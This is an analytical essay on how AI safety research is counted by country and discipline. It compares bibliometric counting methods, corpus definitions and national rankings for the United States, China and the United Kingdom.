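# Who does AI safety research: its concentration by country and discipline, and the evidence for gaps in participation

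## The claim of concentration and how research output is counted

AI safety research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their builders intend without harmful side effects. Much of it is technical, such as methods that let an image classifier flag a picture unlike anything in its training data instead of guessing. Some of it is not, such as the 2021 proposal by Gregory Falco and nineteen co-authors to govern AI safety through independent audits. Researchers define the field's boundary differently. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research on new technologies, includes work on biased systems and on training for users, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) excludes policy research.

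Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) state fairly bluntly that AI safety research comes from a few places. For *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, they examined 608 publications from Scopus, the publisher Elsevier's database of academic literature. They named the United States and the United Kingdom as the main contributors, found that the field relies mostly on computer science, engineering and mathematics, and reported "disciplinary and geographic gaps".

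We can test the claim that a few countries produce most AI safety papers by counting, though the counting is less simple than it looks. It is harder to establish that there are gaps in participation, because a gap is a shortfall against some standard. For example, a country with few AI safety papers may do little AI research of any kind, in which case the shortage is not specific to safety.

### How a bibliometric study works

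The choice of database affects the results of bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) compared OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, with Web of Science, a commercial one. Their national totals differed, particularly for China, Indonesia and Russia. OpenAlex held more Chinese publications than Web of Science in the early years, but fewer from 2016 to 2020.

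The researchers then select the papers on their topic, usually with a keyword search or a trained classifier. They remove duplicates from this set, called the corpus, and merge different versions of an institution's name so that they don't count "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" as two places.

Affiliations are the institutions that authors name on their papers. Scopus supplies them, but the preprint server arXiv, where much AI research first appears, and the medical archive PMC do not record them. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) therefore extracted countries from the papers' own text. It looked first for e-mail addresses, which are easy to detect and usually lead to a country, and used country names elsewhere in the paper when earlier steps failed. Country names are ambiguous, since Jordan may be a person and Georgia may be a US state. The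 process matched 92% of the papers to countries. Leaving out the other 8% does not distort country shares only if those papers are distributed across countries in the same proportions as the matched ones.

Subject categories are even cruder. The Azmi study uses Scopus categories, which are assigned to a journal or proceedings and then applied to every paper in it. A philosopher's essay in a computer science volume therefore counts as computer science, and a paper in a journal with two categories counts under both.

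Only then does the counting begin, and researchers have to decide what to do with a paper whose authors work in different countries.

### Crediting one paper to several countries

A hypothetical paper has two authors at universities in the United States, one in the United Kingdom and one in Kenya, with a US-based author listed first. Three common counting methods would assign credit for this paper to the three countries in three different ways.

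| Counting method | United States | United Kingdom | Kenya | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| First-author | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Whole counting gives full credit to every country with at least one author on the paper. Fractional counting divides one unit of credit among the authors and adds up the shares for each country. First-author counting gives all the credit to the first author's country, so a paper with one Kenyan author counts for Kenya only if that author is listed first.

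With a second paper, written entirely in the United States, whole counting puts the United States on 100% of the papers and the United Kingdom and Kenya on 50% each, for a total of 200%. Each figure is a correct percentage of papers on which a country appears, but the figures overlap, so their sum is not a share of the field. Fractional counting gives 75%, 12.5% and 12.5%, which can be added.

Readers can't always tell which counting method a published table uses. Azmi and colleagues describe using fractional counting for co-authorship and whole counting for keywords. But the twenty countries in their table of publications total 716 papers, more than the 608 in the corpus, so that table must use whole counting. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, an online tool with a page on AI safety, states explicitly that a paper with two authors in Texas and one in Tokyo counts once for the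 United States and once for Japan.

The choice of counting method can change which country ranks second. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) counted 692 papers on AI bias, a subject that some definitions place inside AI safety. British institutions appeared on 79 papers and Chinese institutions on 60, so the United Kingdom leads China under whole counting. Counting by first author puts China ahead, 51 papers to 47. The method also affects counts for companies. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count of papers at three large machine-learning conferences, Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers but counts as the leading organisation on only 42.

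Specialists mostly prefer fractional counting. The OECD's *Bibliometric indicators. 2025 edition highlights* (2025) uses it to compare the largest publishing territories. Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, recommend it for comparisons across fields. They think splitting credit by author is more likely to reflect the work than splitting it by place. If a paper has nine authors in one place and a tenth in another, splitting by author gives the places 0.9 and 0.1, while splitting by place gives each 0.5. An author's share is divided again if they have two employers. If the Kenyan author in the example also held a post at Oxford, Kenya's credit would drop from 0.25 to 0.125 and the United Kingdom's would rise to 0.375, but whole counts would not change.

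None of these counts shows who did what. Clarivate's *Our Recommendations*, guidance from the company that runs Web of Science, rightly notes that whole and fractional counting both rest on assumptions when nobody has described each author's role. First-author counting assumes that the most important contributor is listed first, which fails wherever authors are listed alphabetically. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) records the argument that whole and fractional counts measure different concepts, and this seems the most useful way to interpret them. A whole count measures participation. It is generous to a country with few researchers, so if even a whole count finds almost nobody there, the way researchers divided the credit does not explain the absence.

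### Relative share

A country's share of AI safety papers can show a gap only when it is compared with a baseline, such as the country's share of all AI papers. Dividing the first share by the second gives the country's relative share.

Suppose the world publishes 2,000 AI papers, of which 100 are about safety, and one country publishes 200 of the AI papers, including 6 of the safety papers. The country has 6% of the safety papers and 10% of the AI papers, so its relative share is 6 divided by 10, or 0.6. Dividing safety's share of the country's AI papers (3%) by its share of the world's (5%) gives the same result. A value below 1 means that the country does less safety work than expected from its AI output.

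Bibliometricians call the general form the activity index, which Frame introduced in 1977, according to *Multi-Affiliated Authors Behave Differently across Fields and Host Country Preferences* (2023). It compares the share of a country's research that is in a field with the same share for the world, so it doesn't measure how much the country produces. A small country with three safety papers can score 2 while the largest producer scores 0.9.

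The relative share is also unreliable for countries with few AI papers. At the world rate of 5%, a country with 40 AI papers should have two on safety, so each safety paper changes its relative share by 0.5, and one doctoral student could move it from apparent neglect to apparent parity. For a country with no AI papers, the relative share is undefined. ETO applies a sensible minimum in a different tool, which covers research across borders. According to that tool's *Documentation*, it leaves out any pair of countries with fewer than 25 joint publications in a year, because errors in matching authors to places could overwhelm the figure.

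The index also changes when the field's boundaries are redrawn. *Impact of a reclassification of Web of Science articles on bibliometric indicators* (2024) reports that countries' scores changed when papers were moved from one scheme of disciplines to another, because the proportion of papers that moved differed between countries. The same must be true of AI safety, whose boundaries are much less settled than those of an established discipline.

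### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient measures inequality among a set of contributors, though economists use it mostly for incomes. It runs from 0, when all contribute equally, towards 1, when one contributes everything. It equals the average absolute difference between all possible pairs of contributors, including each paired with itself, divided by twice the average contribution.

Suppose four countries publish 7, 1, 1 and 1 papers, an average of 2.5 each. They form 16 ordered pairs, including each country paired with itself. Six pairs match the leading country with another and differ by 6 papers. The other ten don't differ, so the average difference is 36/16, or 2.25. The Gini coefficient is this difference divided by twice the average number of papers, which is 2.25/5, or 0.45.

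Adding four more countries that published nothing raises the coefficient to 0.725, even though the papers are the same. A Gini coefficient therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the calculation included countries with no papers.

Shrestha and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.78 for first-authored papers on AI bias across the 52 countries that contributed. Across 193 countries, roughly the membership of the United Nations, the coefficient for the same papers is about 0.94. Leaving out non-contributors can also reverse a comparison, as their figures for institutions show. They found 0.59 among 703 institutions when they counted all authors and 0.39 among 369 institutions when they counted only first authors, and concluded that leadership is more widely spread than participation. But the other 334 institutions contributed to papers without leading any. When they are included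 as zeros, the first-author coefficient rises to 0.68, which makes leadership more unequal than participation across the same 703 institutions.

### Three meanings of concentration

People who call a field concentrated may mean that the leader has a large share, that there are few contributors, or that contributors' shares are very unequal. A field can be concentrated in one of these senses but not in another. Here are three invented fields, each with 100 papers.

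| How the 100 papers divide | Leader's share | Contributing countries | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries with 50 each | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| One country with 50, fifty with 1 each | 50% | 51 | 0.48 |
| Ten countries with 9 each, ten with 1 each | 9% | 20 | 0.40 |

The field that only two countries work in has a Gini coefficient of 0 because they produce equal shares of the papers, though nobody would call the field open. The last field has no dominant country, but its coefficient is close to that of the field where one country produces half the papers.

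Azmi and colleagues use two of these meanings. They refer to the leaders' shares when they name the United States and the United Kingdom, and to who is missing when they report geographic gaps. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. If the American share fell by half and Germany and China gained all of the difference, Africa would be no better represented than before.

### What paper counts miss

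Much AI safety research never becomes a paper in a database. ETO warns that military and commercial researchers may never publish their work, and that it cannot tell how much hidden research exists. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sets out to look beyond journals, but it used only public information and concedes that it mostly caught work that could already be put in a paper. Conference counts are narrower still. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* lists workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts among its exclusions, and calls them "a large part of safety work".

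Language also affects which research is counted. Scopus accepts articles in any language if the title, abstract and keywords are in English, according to the Public Knowledge Project, which makes software for academic journals. Elsevier's *Content policy and selection* adds that a journal needs an English home page, and that selectors consider how often articles in Scopus already cite it, which must disadvantage journals whose readers publish elsewhere. As a result, Scopus is almost entirely in English, as is Web of Science, according to *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024). English is less dominant in broader indexes such as Dimensions. *A smack of all neighbouring languages* (Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière, 2025) found that English made up 85.5% of publications there in 2023, down from 93.9% in 1990, with Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish growing fastest.

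The loss is probably uneven across AI safety research. Pradier and colleagues found that nearly all work in the natural sciences and engineering is in English, and somewhat less in the social sciences and humanities. A Brazilian paper on AI regulation is therefore less likely to appear in an English-language corpus than a Brazilian paper on adversarial attacks. The size of the loss is especially uncertain for China. ETO limits its Almanac to papers with an English title or abstract, partly because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language data hard to get, and it asks readers to treat its figures on China with particular care.

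These omissions skew the count in different directions. Counting unpublished work at OpenAI or Anthropic would mostly add to the American total, while counting papers in Chinese, Portuguese or Indonesian would add to totals elsewhere. These effects may not cancel out.

Counts by country assign each paper according to its authors' affiliations, which do not show their nationality. In ETO's example, a professor born and raised in Chicago counts towards Japan once she moves to the University of Tokyo, while her earlier papers from Texas still count as American. The same rule counts a Kenyan doctoral student at Stanford towards the United States and a British lecturer in Nairobi towards Kenya. Some researchers try to address this by classifying names. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) builds such a classifier for Chinese names in Roman script, but cautions that it does not identify nationality,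 citizenship, ethnicity or location.

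## Which papers count as AI safety research

Counting AI safety papers by country requires first deciding which papers are about AI safety. Researchers have done this in at least four ways, producing corpora that range from 608 documents over thirty years to roughly 56,000 articles over six. National rankings change with the definition. Chinese institutions appear on 8% of the documents that Azmi and colleagues collected and on 12% of the articles in ETO's *AI safety*, the current Almanac page on the subject, and they rank first in a 2025 count that also includes fairness and privacy.

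Every method of selecting papers includes some that aren't about AI safety and misses some that are. Precision is the share of the selected papers that are about safety. Recall is the share of all safety papers that the method finds. If there are 1,000 safety papers in the world and a search returns 200 papers, 180 of which are about safety, its precision is 90% but its recall is only 18%. Researchers can estimate precision by reading a sample of the selected papers. Recall is much harder to estimate because it depends on how many safety papers the search missed.

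### Searching for words

Juric, Sandic and Brcic made an early attempt to measure the field in *AI safety* (2020). They split the subject into eleven areas, including AI ethics, fairness, value alignment, interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs) and reward hacking (when a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted). They wrote a separate query for each area and adjusted it in Scopus until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant, then ran the same queries in Web of Science and Google Scholar. They left out verifiability because no query for it gave clean results.

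The corpus covered 1985 to 2019, and interpretability contributed most to its growth. Much of the corpus doesn't resemble what people now think of as AI safety. *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of the technical papers than any other journal, and the common keywords included "fuzzy systems" and "genetic algorithms", two older techniques.

Azmi and colleagues ran a far simpler search, looking in Scopus for documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. Their corpus runs from 1995 to June 2025, but only 74 of its 608 documents are from 2019 or earlier. In Juric and colleagues' corpus, which stops in 2019, the keyword "machine learning" alone occurs 3,052 times. Even if some of those are duplicates, their eleven queries must have found many times more research from the same years than the two-phrase search did.

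The counts differ because most people who work on these problems don't call them AI safety. A paper on making an image classifier withstand doctored pictures will probably mention "adversarial robustness" in its abstract and may never use the broader term. The phrase search found 17 papers from the proceedings of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and eight from the series that publishes the proceedings of ICML, another large machine-learning conference. The 2026 count, an online tracker of conference papers, lists 2,328 safety papers from NeurIPS, ICML and a third conference, ICLR. The Azmi corpus includes seven papers from DeepMind, while the tracker includes 107.

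A phrase search also measures how popular the phrase is. The Azmi corpus contains 31 documents from 2019 and 198 from 2024, and some of that increase may come from researchers who adopted a fashionable label for work they were already doing.

### Louisville and the aircraft batteries

The Azmi corpus is small enough for one person to change its rankings. The University of Louisville and Oxford tie for first among institutions, with 25 papers each, compared with 11 for Stanford and eight for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at Louisville who has published on the safety of very advanced AI since at least 2013, also has 25 papers in the corpus, so he almost certainly accounts for Louisville's entire total.

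The same table lists Louisville's engineering school as a separate institution with 16 papers, so it probably shows much of this work twice. If all of Yampolskiy's papers count towards the United States, he accounts for 11% of the American total of 227. His papers are clearly about AI safety and belong in the corpus, but the ranking is not evidence that Louisville is as large a centre for the subject as Oxford.

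Other papers in the corpus don't belong there. The fifteenth most cited paper reviews machine-learning methods for estimating the state of aircraft propulsion batteries. It was presumably included because its abstract or keywords contain one of the two phrases. Azmi and colleagues say they removed unrelated documents, but they missed this one, even though unrelated papers are easiest to spot among the twenty most cited.

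The ninth most cited paper presents a framework for explainable AI abbreviated as SAFE-AI, and Scopus probably matched the abbreviation. The paper would still count as AI safety research under most definitions, which usually include explainability. But the search would also have returned a paper on any other subject with the same acronym.

The search required only that a document mention AI safety in its title, abstract or keywords. "AI safety" is a keyword on 223 of the documents and "safe AI" on 50, so more than half have neither keyword. Those documents matched on their title or abstract, where safety may be the main subject or a passing remark.

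The study is also inconsistent in several places. The abstract gives 3,971 citations and the main text 6,071. The first figure must be right, because the reported average of 6.53 citations per paper, multiplied by 608 papers, gives about 3,970. The text also says that only 12 papers have 20 or more citations, although every paper in the top-twenty list has at least 46. This mistake seems to come from reading a row of citations-per-year figures as totals.

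The selection rule is a more serious problem. Azmi and colleagues write that they selected "the 608 most cited publications", but 608 is probably the number of documents that remained after cleaning, because the corpus includes 15 conference reviews and an erratum, which hardly anybody cites. If they did drop the least cited documents, the corpus would favour older papers and famous institutions, and its growth curve would mean little, since new papers have had little time to collect citations. They also say that they kept only original, peer-reviewed work, which would exclude an erratum. Another researcher could not be sure of rebuilding the same corpus from this description.

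### A longer list of keywords

A longer list of keywords can find more of the relevant papers, but it also widens the subject. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of AI from Stanford University's institute HAI, counts papers on responsible AI, which covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. It searched for about sixty keywords in papers accepted at four general AI conferences (AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) and two specialist ones, AIES on ethics and FAccT on fairness, accountability and transparency. It found 1,521 papers for 2025, up 19% from 1,278 the year before. Security and safety was the largest category, with 641 papers.

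Stanford HAI's keywords fit AI safety loosely. They include "causality", "fraud detection" and "differential privacy" (adding noise to data so that nobody can identify an individual), and many papers with those words have little to do with whether an AI system does what its builders intend. The list omits "alignment" and "robustness", so a paper on training a language model to follow its users' intentions counts only if it also contains a listed word, such as "safety".

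Papers that matched a keyword still had to be checked for relevance. People checked those with the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", which in statistics often has nothing to do with discrimination. A language model was used to check the titles and abstracts of the rest. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) had used the same keywords, but people had checked all the matches, so the figures for 2025 may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones.

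FAccT provides a rough test of the keywords' recall. The conference covers fairness, accountability and transparency, so nearly all of its papers should count as responsible AI, but only 67% do. At AIES the figure is 55%. Some of the uncounted papers may fall outside the four categories, but such a large shortfall suggests that the keywords miss many relevant papers.

### Training a classifier on a definition

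ETO defines AI safety research as research whose main subject is how to get AI systems to "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" once people are using them. This includes work on robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, unwanted bias, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It excludes most research on privacy, as well as research agendas, surveys of researchers, and uses of AI to make something else safer, as in crime prevention. Research on public policy is less likely to qualify, because it usually aims to change the incentives of others who build AI.

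In ETO's examples, an article on how to make an AI system follow utilitarian values probably counts as AI safety research, but one arguing that AI developers should prefer utilitarian ethics because it is better than an ethics of duty probably doesn't. A study of how AI might eventually destabilise governments doesn't count, because the harm has to follow directly from what a deployed system does.

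Several of the most cited documents in the Azmi corpus would probably fail ETO's rules. Besides the battery review, they include an article on the threats that AI poses to human health and existence (the second most cited), an essay on the rhetoric of an AI race (fifth) and a survey of machine-learning researchers (fourteenth). ETO would also exclude the Azmi study itself, because it is a bibliometric analysis. The smaller corpus therefore contains kinds of writing that ETO deliberately leaves out, and is not simply a sample of the larger one.

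To apply the definition to millions of articles, ETO used a method called weak supervision. Staff at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, labelled articles as AI safety or not, refining the definition over several rounds. The team then wrote simple rules that each assign a label based on a clue such as a keyword or the year of publication, and kept the rules that had a precision of at least 74% on labelled articles. Together, these rules produced rough labels for a much larger set of articles. The team trained a classifier on the rough labels, tested it on articles they had set aside, and ran it on every English-language AI article in ETO's database.

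The 74% applies to each rule separately. Combining rules usually cancels some of their errors, so the figure does not mean that a quarter of ETO's articles are false positives. A classifier trained this way can also recognise a safety article that contains none of the original keywords, which a keyword search cannot. But if most of the rules make the same mistake, the classifier will tend to learn it.

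ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. The two periods share five years, so the totals can't be added. Annual output roughly quadrupled over each period, but AI research as a whole also grew quickly, so safety stayed at about 2% of it. ETO's current page covers 2019 to 2024 and gives no total, but it lists 11,829 articles for the United States, or 21% of the field, which implies a total of about 56,000.

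Safety's share of AI research may have risen slightly since then. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles from 2019 to 2024 dealt with medicine, roughly 10% of all English-language AI research. That implies a total of about two million articles, of which the 56,000 on safety make up 2.8%. But all of these figures are rounded, and ETO had improved its database in the meantime, so the rise from 2% could easily be an artefact.

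ETO calls its definition "very broad", warns that the classifier sometimes produces false positives, and asks readers to treat the numbers as estimates. It adds that someone worried mainly about the long-term dangers of more capable AI may have a different body of research in mind. ETO also includes articles with no recorded affiliation in its overall totals but cannot credit them to a country, which lowers every country's share.

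### Asking a language model

The 2026 tracker uses a narrower definition and relies on a language model to apply it. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, classified all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, based on their titles and abstracts. Each paper went into one of four classes: AI safety, meaning risks from the most advanced systems and from systems that pursue the wrong goals; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

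Much of what ETO counts therefore falls outside the tracker's safety class, including most work on bias. The boundary is especially awkward for interpretability, the largest subject among the tracker's safety papers, because explainable AI, which overlaps with it heavily, belongs to another class. Juric and colleagues treated the two as a single area, and Stanford HAI puts both under transparency, which it separates from security and safety. A paper on why a neural network gave a certain answer might or might not count as safety research, depending on who classifies it and perhaps on which term it uses.

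A language model can identify safety papers whatever vocabulary they use, but its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a keyword search. The tracker's builders say the boundaries between their classes are fuzzy. They publish their instructions and the model's reasoning for every safety paper, so readers can check individual decisions. They also revised the instructions until the classification seemed fair by their own criteria, but this process doesn't measure how often the classification is wrong.

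### Why one share is flat and another rises

The share of accepted papers that the tracker counts as safety research rose about 25-fold, from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Stanford HAI found that responsible AI made up about 8% of papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025, and that this share had been flat since 2019 except at AAAI, where it fell from around 13% in 2024. The two results look hard to reconcile without the yearly figures, because the tracker covers three of those four conferences.

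| Year | Papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Tracker: safety papers | Tracker: safety share | Stanford HAI: responsible AI papers, six conferences | Stanford HAI: security and safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 329 | 162 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 489 | 168 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 644 | 215 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 696 | 285 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 992 | 276 |
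| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 1,278 | 521 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,521 | 641 |

Between 2019 and 2025, the three conferences grew 4.5-fold. Responsible AI papers grew 4.6-fold, so their share barely changed. The number of safety papers in the tracker grew 83-fold.

Stanford HAI's security and safety papers alone grew only 4.0-fold, so the tracker's exclusion of privacy and fairness from its safety class does not account for the difference in growth. The two counts are fairly close for 2025, with 641 papers at six conferences for Stanford HAI and 744 at three for the tracker, but far apart for 2019, with 162 and nine.

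So the disagreement is mostly about whether the older work counts as AI safety. Many researchers were already studying how to fool or defend classifiers in 2019, and Juric and colleagues recorded strong growth in this field, called adversarial robustness, by then. Stanford HAI counts those papers because its keywords include "adversarial attack". Most of them evidently don't fit a class defined by advanced systems and misaligned goals, which few papers at these conferences discussed before large language models became widespread. The tracker's share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, and most papers at the 2024 conferences were written after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

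Each method is probably also biased toward the result it gave. A fixed list of keywords without "alignment" will miss more papers as researchers move to newer topics, which lowers the later figures. A language model from 2026 may classify a 2019 paper by what safety has come to mean since, which would lower the early figures. Small errors matter a great deal when there are so few papers at the start. If the model had missed nine safety papers in 2019, the 25-fold rise in share would shrink to about 12-fold.

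Even so, a large rise would remain. Research on the dangers of advanced AI went from almost nothing to a substantial part of these conferences, while research on the wider set of concerns that Stanford HAI tracks grew about as fast as the conferences did. ETO's 2% is consistent with both findings because it is a share of all AI research, including many applied papers in fields such as medicine.

### The four corpora compared

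| Source | Years | Size | What it includes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azmi and colleagues | 1995 to June 2025 | 608 documents | Scopus documents that mention "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords | Work on robustness, interpretability and similar problems that never uses either phrase |
| ETO | 2019 to 2024 | About 56,000 articles | Robustness, explainability, alignment, bias, monitoring and control | Most research on privacy and public policy; articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract |
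| Conference tracker | 2019 to 2026 | 2,328 of 55,794 papers | Papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS on advanced systems and misaligned goals | Fairness and explainable AI; journals, workshops, preprints and reports |
| Stanford HAI | 2025 | 1,521 papers | Papers at six conferences on privacy, fairness, transparency, or security and safety | Alignment papers with none of the keywords; everything outside the six conferences |

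## The leading countries: the United States, China and the United Kingdom

The United States has the most AI safety papers in the counts by Azmi and colleagues and by ETO. China has the most in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the AI Index chapter, which covers six conferences and where China had about twice as many papers as the United States in 2025. The United Kingdom ranks second in the count by Azmi and colleagues and fourth in the other two.

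| Country or territory | Azmi and colleagues, 1995 to June 2025 | ETO, 2019 to 2024 | ETO, highly cited articles | Stanford HAI, responsible AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 227 (37.3%) | 11,829 (21%) | 1,643 (30%) | 394 (25.9%) |
| China | 49 (8.1%) | 6,772 (12%) | 916 (16%) | 812 (53.4%) |
| United Kingdom | 115 (18.9%) | 2,471 (4%) | 313 (6%) | 103 (6.8%) |
| Germany | 55 (9.0%) | 2,588 (5%) | 264 (5%) | 68 (4.5%) |
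| India | 27 (4.4%) | 2,327 (4%) | 100 (2%) | Outside the top ten |
| Canada | 28 (4.6%) | 1,486 (3%) | 209 (4%) | 54 (3.6%) |
| Australia | 30 (4.9%) | 1,186 (2%) | 230 (4%) | 84 (5.5%) |
| Singapore | 17 (2.8%) | Outside the top ten | 165 (3%) | 112 (7.4%) |
| Hong Kong | 11 (1.8%) | Outside the top ten | Outside the top ten | 98 (6.4%) |

ETO's highly cited articles are the 10% with the most citations in each publication year. Stanford HAI publishes only the counts, so the percentages in the last column are those counts divided by 1,521 papers. The counts for its ten leading countries and territories add up to 1,811, more than the number of papers, so joint papers are counted more than once, as in the other tables.

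The ranking also depends on which places are grouped together. Azmi and colleagues list Hong Kong separately, and adding its 11 papers to China's 49 could move China ahead of Germany. The ten European countries in their table total 290 papers, more than the United States, though this counts some joint papers within Europe more than once. In its first release, covering 2017 to 2022, ETO found European authors on 19% of safety articles and Chinese authors on 12%.

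### The 65% figure

Azmi and colleagues write that the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany "account for over 65% of the total research output". They evidently added 227, 115 and 55 to get 397, which is 65.3% of 608. But that sum counts joint papers more than once, so the figure would be right only if no paper had authors in two of the three countries. At the other extreme, if every British and German paper also had an American co-author, the three countries would have 227 papers between them, or 37.3%.

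The true figure is between these limits, and probably well below 65%, because Azmi and colleagues found that the strongest co-authorship links in the corpus are among these three countries.

Another way to handle the overlap is to compare credits instead of papers. The three leaders have 55% of the 716 credits held by the twenty countries in the table. Their share of all credits must be lower, perhaps about half, because countries outside the top twenty have some too. That is still very concentrated, and the United States alone appears on more than a third of the papers.

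### Why the United Kingdom ranks second in one table

The United Kingdom has more than twice as many papers as Germany in the Azmi table but slightly fewer in ETO's. China has less than half as many papers as the United Kingdom in the Azmi table, but nearly three times as many articles in ETO's and almost eight times as many papers in Stanford HAI's.

The most likely explanation is the Azmi search, which found only papers that mention "AI safety" or "safe AI". A rough measure of how much the search favoured a country is the number of its papers in the Azmi corpus for every 100 of its articles in ETO's. That number is 4.7 for the United Kingdom, 2.1 for Germany, 1.9 for the United States, 1.2 for India and 0.7 for China. The two corpora cover different periods, but almost nine in ten of the Azmi papers appeared after 2019, so the difference in periods can't explain much of this variation.

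British researchers may simply use the phrase more often. They may also write more of the philosophy and policy papers that the Azmi search includes and ETO mostly excludes. The Azmi corpus contains 12 papers from the journal *Philosophical Studies*, 10 from *AI and Society* and five chapters of an Oxford University Press book on the ethics of AI. Azmi and colleagues don't break down subjects by country, so it is unclear which explanation matters more.

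The British position in the Azmi table rests mostly on universities. Oxford has 25 papers, Imperial College London and Cambridge have 11 each, York and Liverpool have nine each, and Edinburgh has eight. DeepMind, the only British company among the twenty leading institutions, has seven. The counts for these seven institutions add up to 80, which is at most 70% of the British total because some papers may be joint. Without Oxford's papers, the United Kingdom would still have at least 90 and would comfortably keep second place.

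DeepMind probably contributes more to British research than the seven papers found by the phrase search, which misses much technical work. It may add little to the United Kingdom's count in ETO's table too. DeepMind isn't among ETO's ten leading companies, the last of which is China's Baidu, with 76 articles. Either DeepMind published fewer articles than Baidu under its own name, or ETO counts its work under Google, which is listed as American. If ETO counts it under Google, some research from London counts towards the United States.

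Where the United Kingdom ranks fourth, it is close to third. In ETO's table it is 117 articles behind Germany, and it ranks third among highly cited articles. In Stanford HAI's table it is nine papers behind Singapore. Over 2019 to 2024 as a whole, Stanford HAI credited it with 485 responsible AI papers, third behind the United States (3,158) and China (1,100). Outside the Azmi table, the United Kingdom is usually third or fourth, far behind the United States and China.

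### ETO's falling American share

The American share of ETO's corpus has fallen by about half over three releases, while the Chinese share has stayed at 12%. The number of articles from each country has followed a different pattern.

| Period | All safety articles | US share | US articles | China's share | Chinese articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | About 12,000 | 12% | About 3,600 |
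| 2018 to 2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | About 13,500 | 12% | About 5,400 |
| 2019 to 2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 11,829 | 12% | 6,772 |

The American total hardly changed while the corpus nearly doubled, so the American share fell. This may be because American research stagnated while research elsewhere grew, or because more articles lacked an affiliation.

The country shares already look odd in the second release, which had about 15,000 more articles than the first. Based on ETO's reported shares, the United States accounted for about 1,500 of the increase, China for 1,800 and Europe for 2,400. Together they made up 38% of the growth, compared with 71% of the first corpus. Either research surged in the rest of the world or many of the additional articles had no country recorded.

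The third release can't be reconciled with the second unless ETO's records changed. The third covers 2019–2024 instead of 2018–2023, so it drops the articles from 2018 and adds those from 2024. The American total fell by about 1,700, which means American researchers would have had to publish about 1,700 fewer articles in 2024 than in 2018. But according to ETO's current page, American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Both can be true only if output collapsed between 2018 and 2019, and there is no evidence of that in ETO's figures. Rounding doesn't explain the discrepancy, because even if the second corpus had only 42,500 articles and the American share was 29.5%, the United States would have had more than 12,500.

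ETO must therefore have dropped some American articles from the corpus or lost their affiliations. Lost affiliations seem more likely, because the whole corpus kept growing at a plausible rate. The ten leading countries in the current table have about 31,800 articles, or 57% of the corpus, even though joint articles count more than once. In the Azmi table, the ten leading countries have 593 papers, or 98%. Smaller countries may explain part of the difference, but each has fewer than 931 articles, so it would take many of them to fill the gap.

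The 21% is therefore best read as a minimum, because it is the share of articles that ETO can identify as American. The share among articles with a known country must be higher. Some of the data may be missing because arXiv doesn't record affiliations, though ETO doesn't say how many of its articles come from there.

### Growth since 2019

Growth rates better show how the leading countries are changing. ETO publishes each country's total output for 2019 to 2024 and its growth between those two years, but not its output in each year. If output grew by the same percentage every year, the total and the growth rate are enough to calculate output in 2019 and 2024.

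China published 6,772 articles from 2019 to 2024, and its annual output grew by 365% over that period. If output grew at a constant rate, about 36% a year, China published about 460 articles in 2019 and about 2,130 in 2024.

| Country | Growth, 2019 to 2024 | Estimated articles in 2019 | Estimated articles in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 1,510 | 2,500 |
| China | 365% | 460 | 2,130 |
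| India | 1,481% | 65 | 1,020 |
| Germany | 139% | 270 | 640 |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 270 | 590 |

By this estimate, China published about 30% as many safety articles as the United States in 2019 and 85% as many in 2024. A six-year total doesn't show this change, because it counts the early years, when the United States was far ahead, the same as the latest one. The yearly figures are approximate, because growth was surely less smooth than the estimate assumes.

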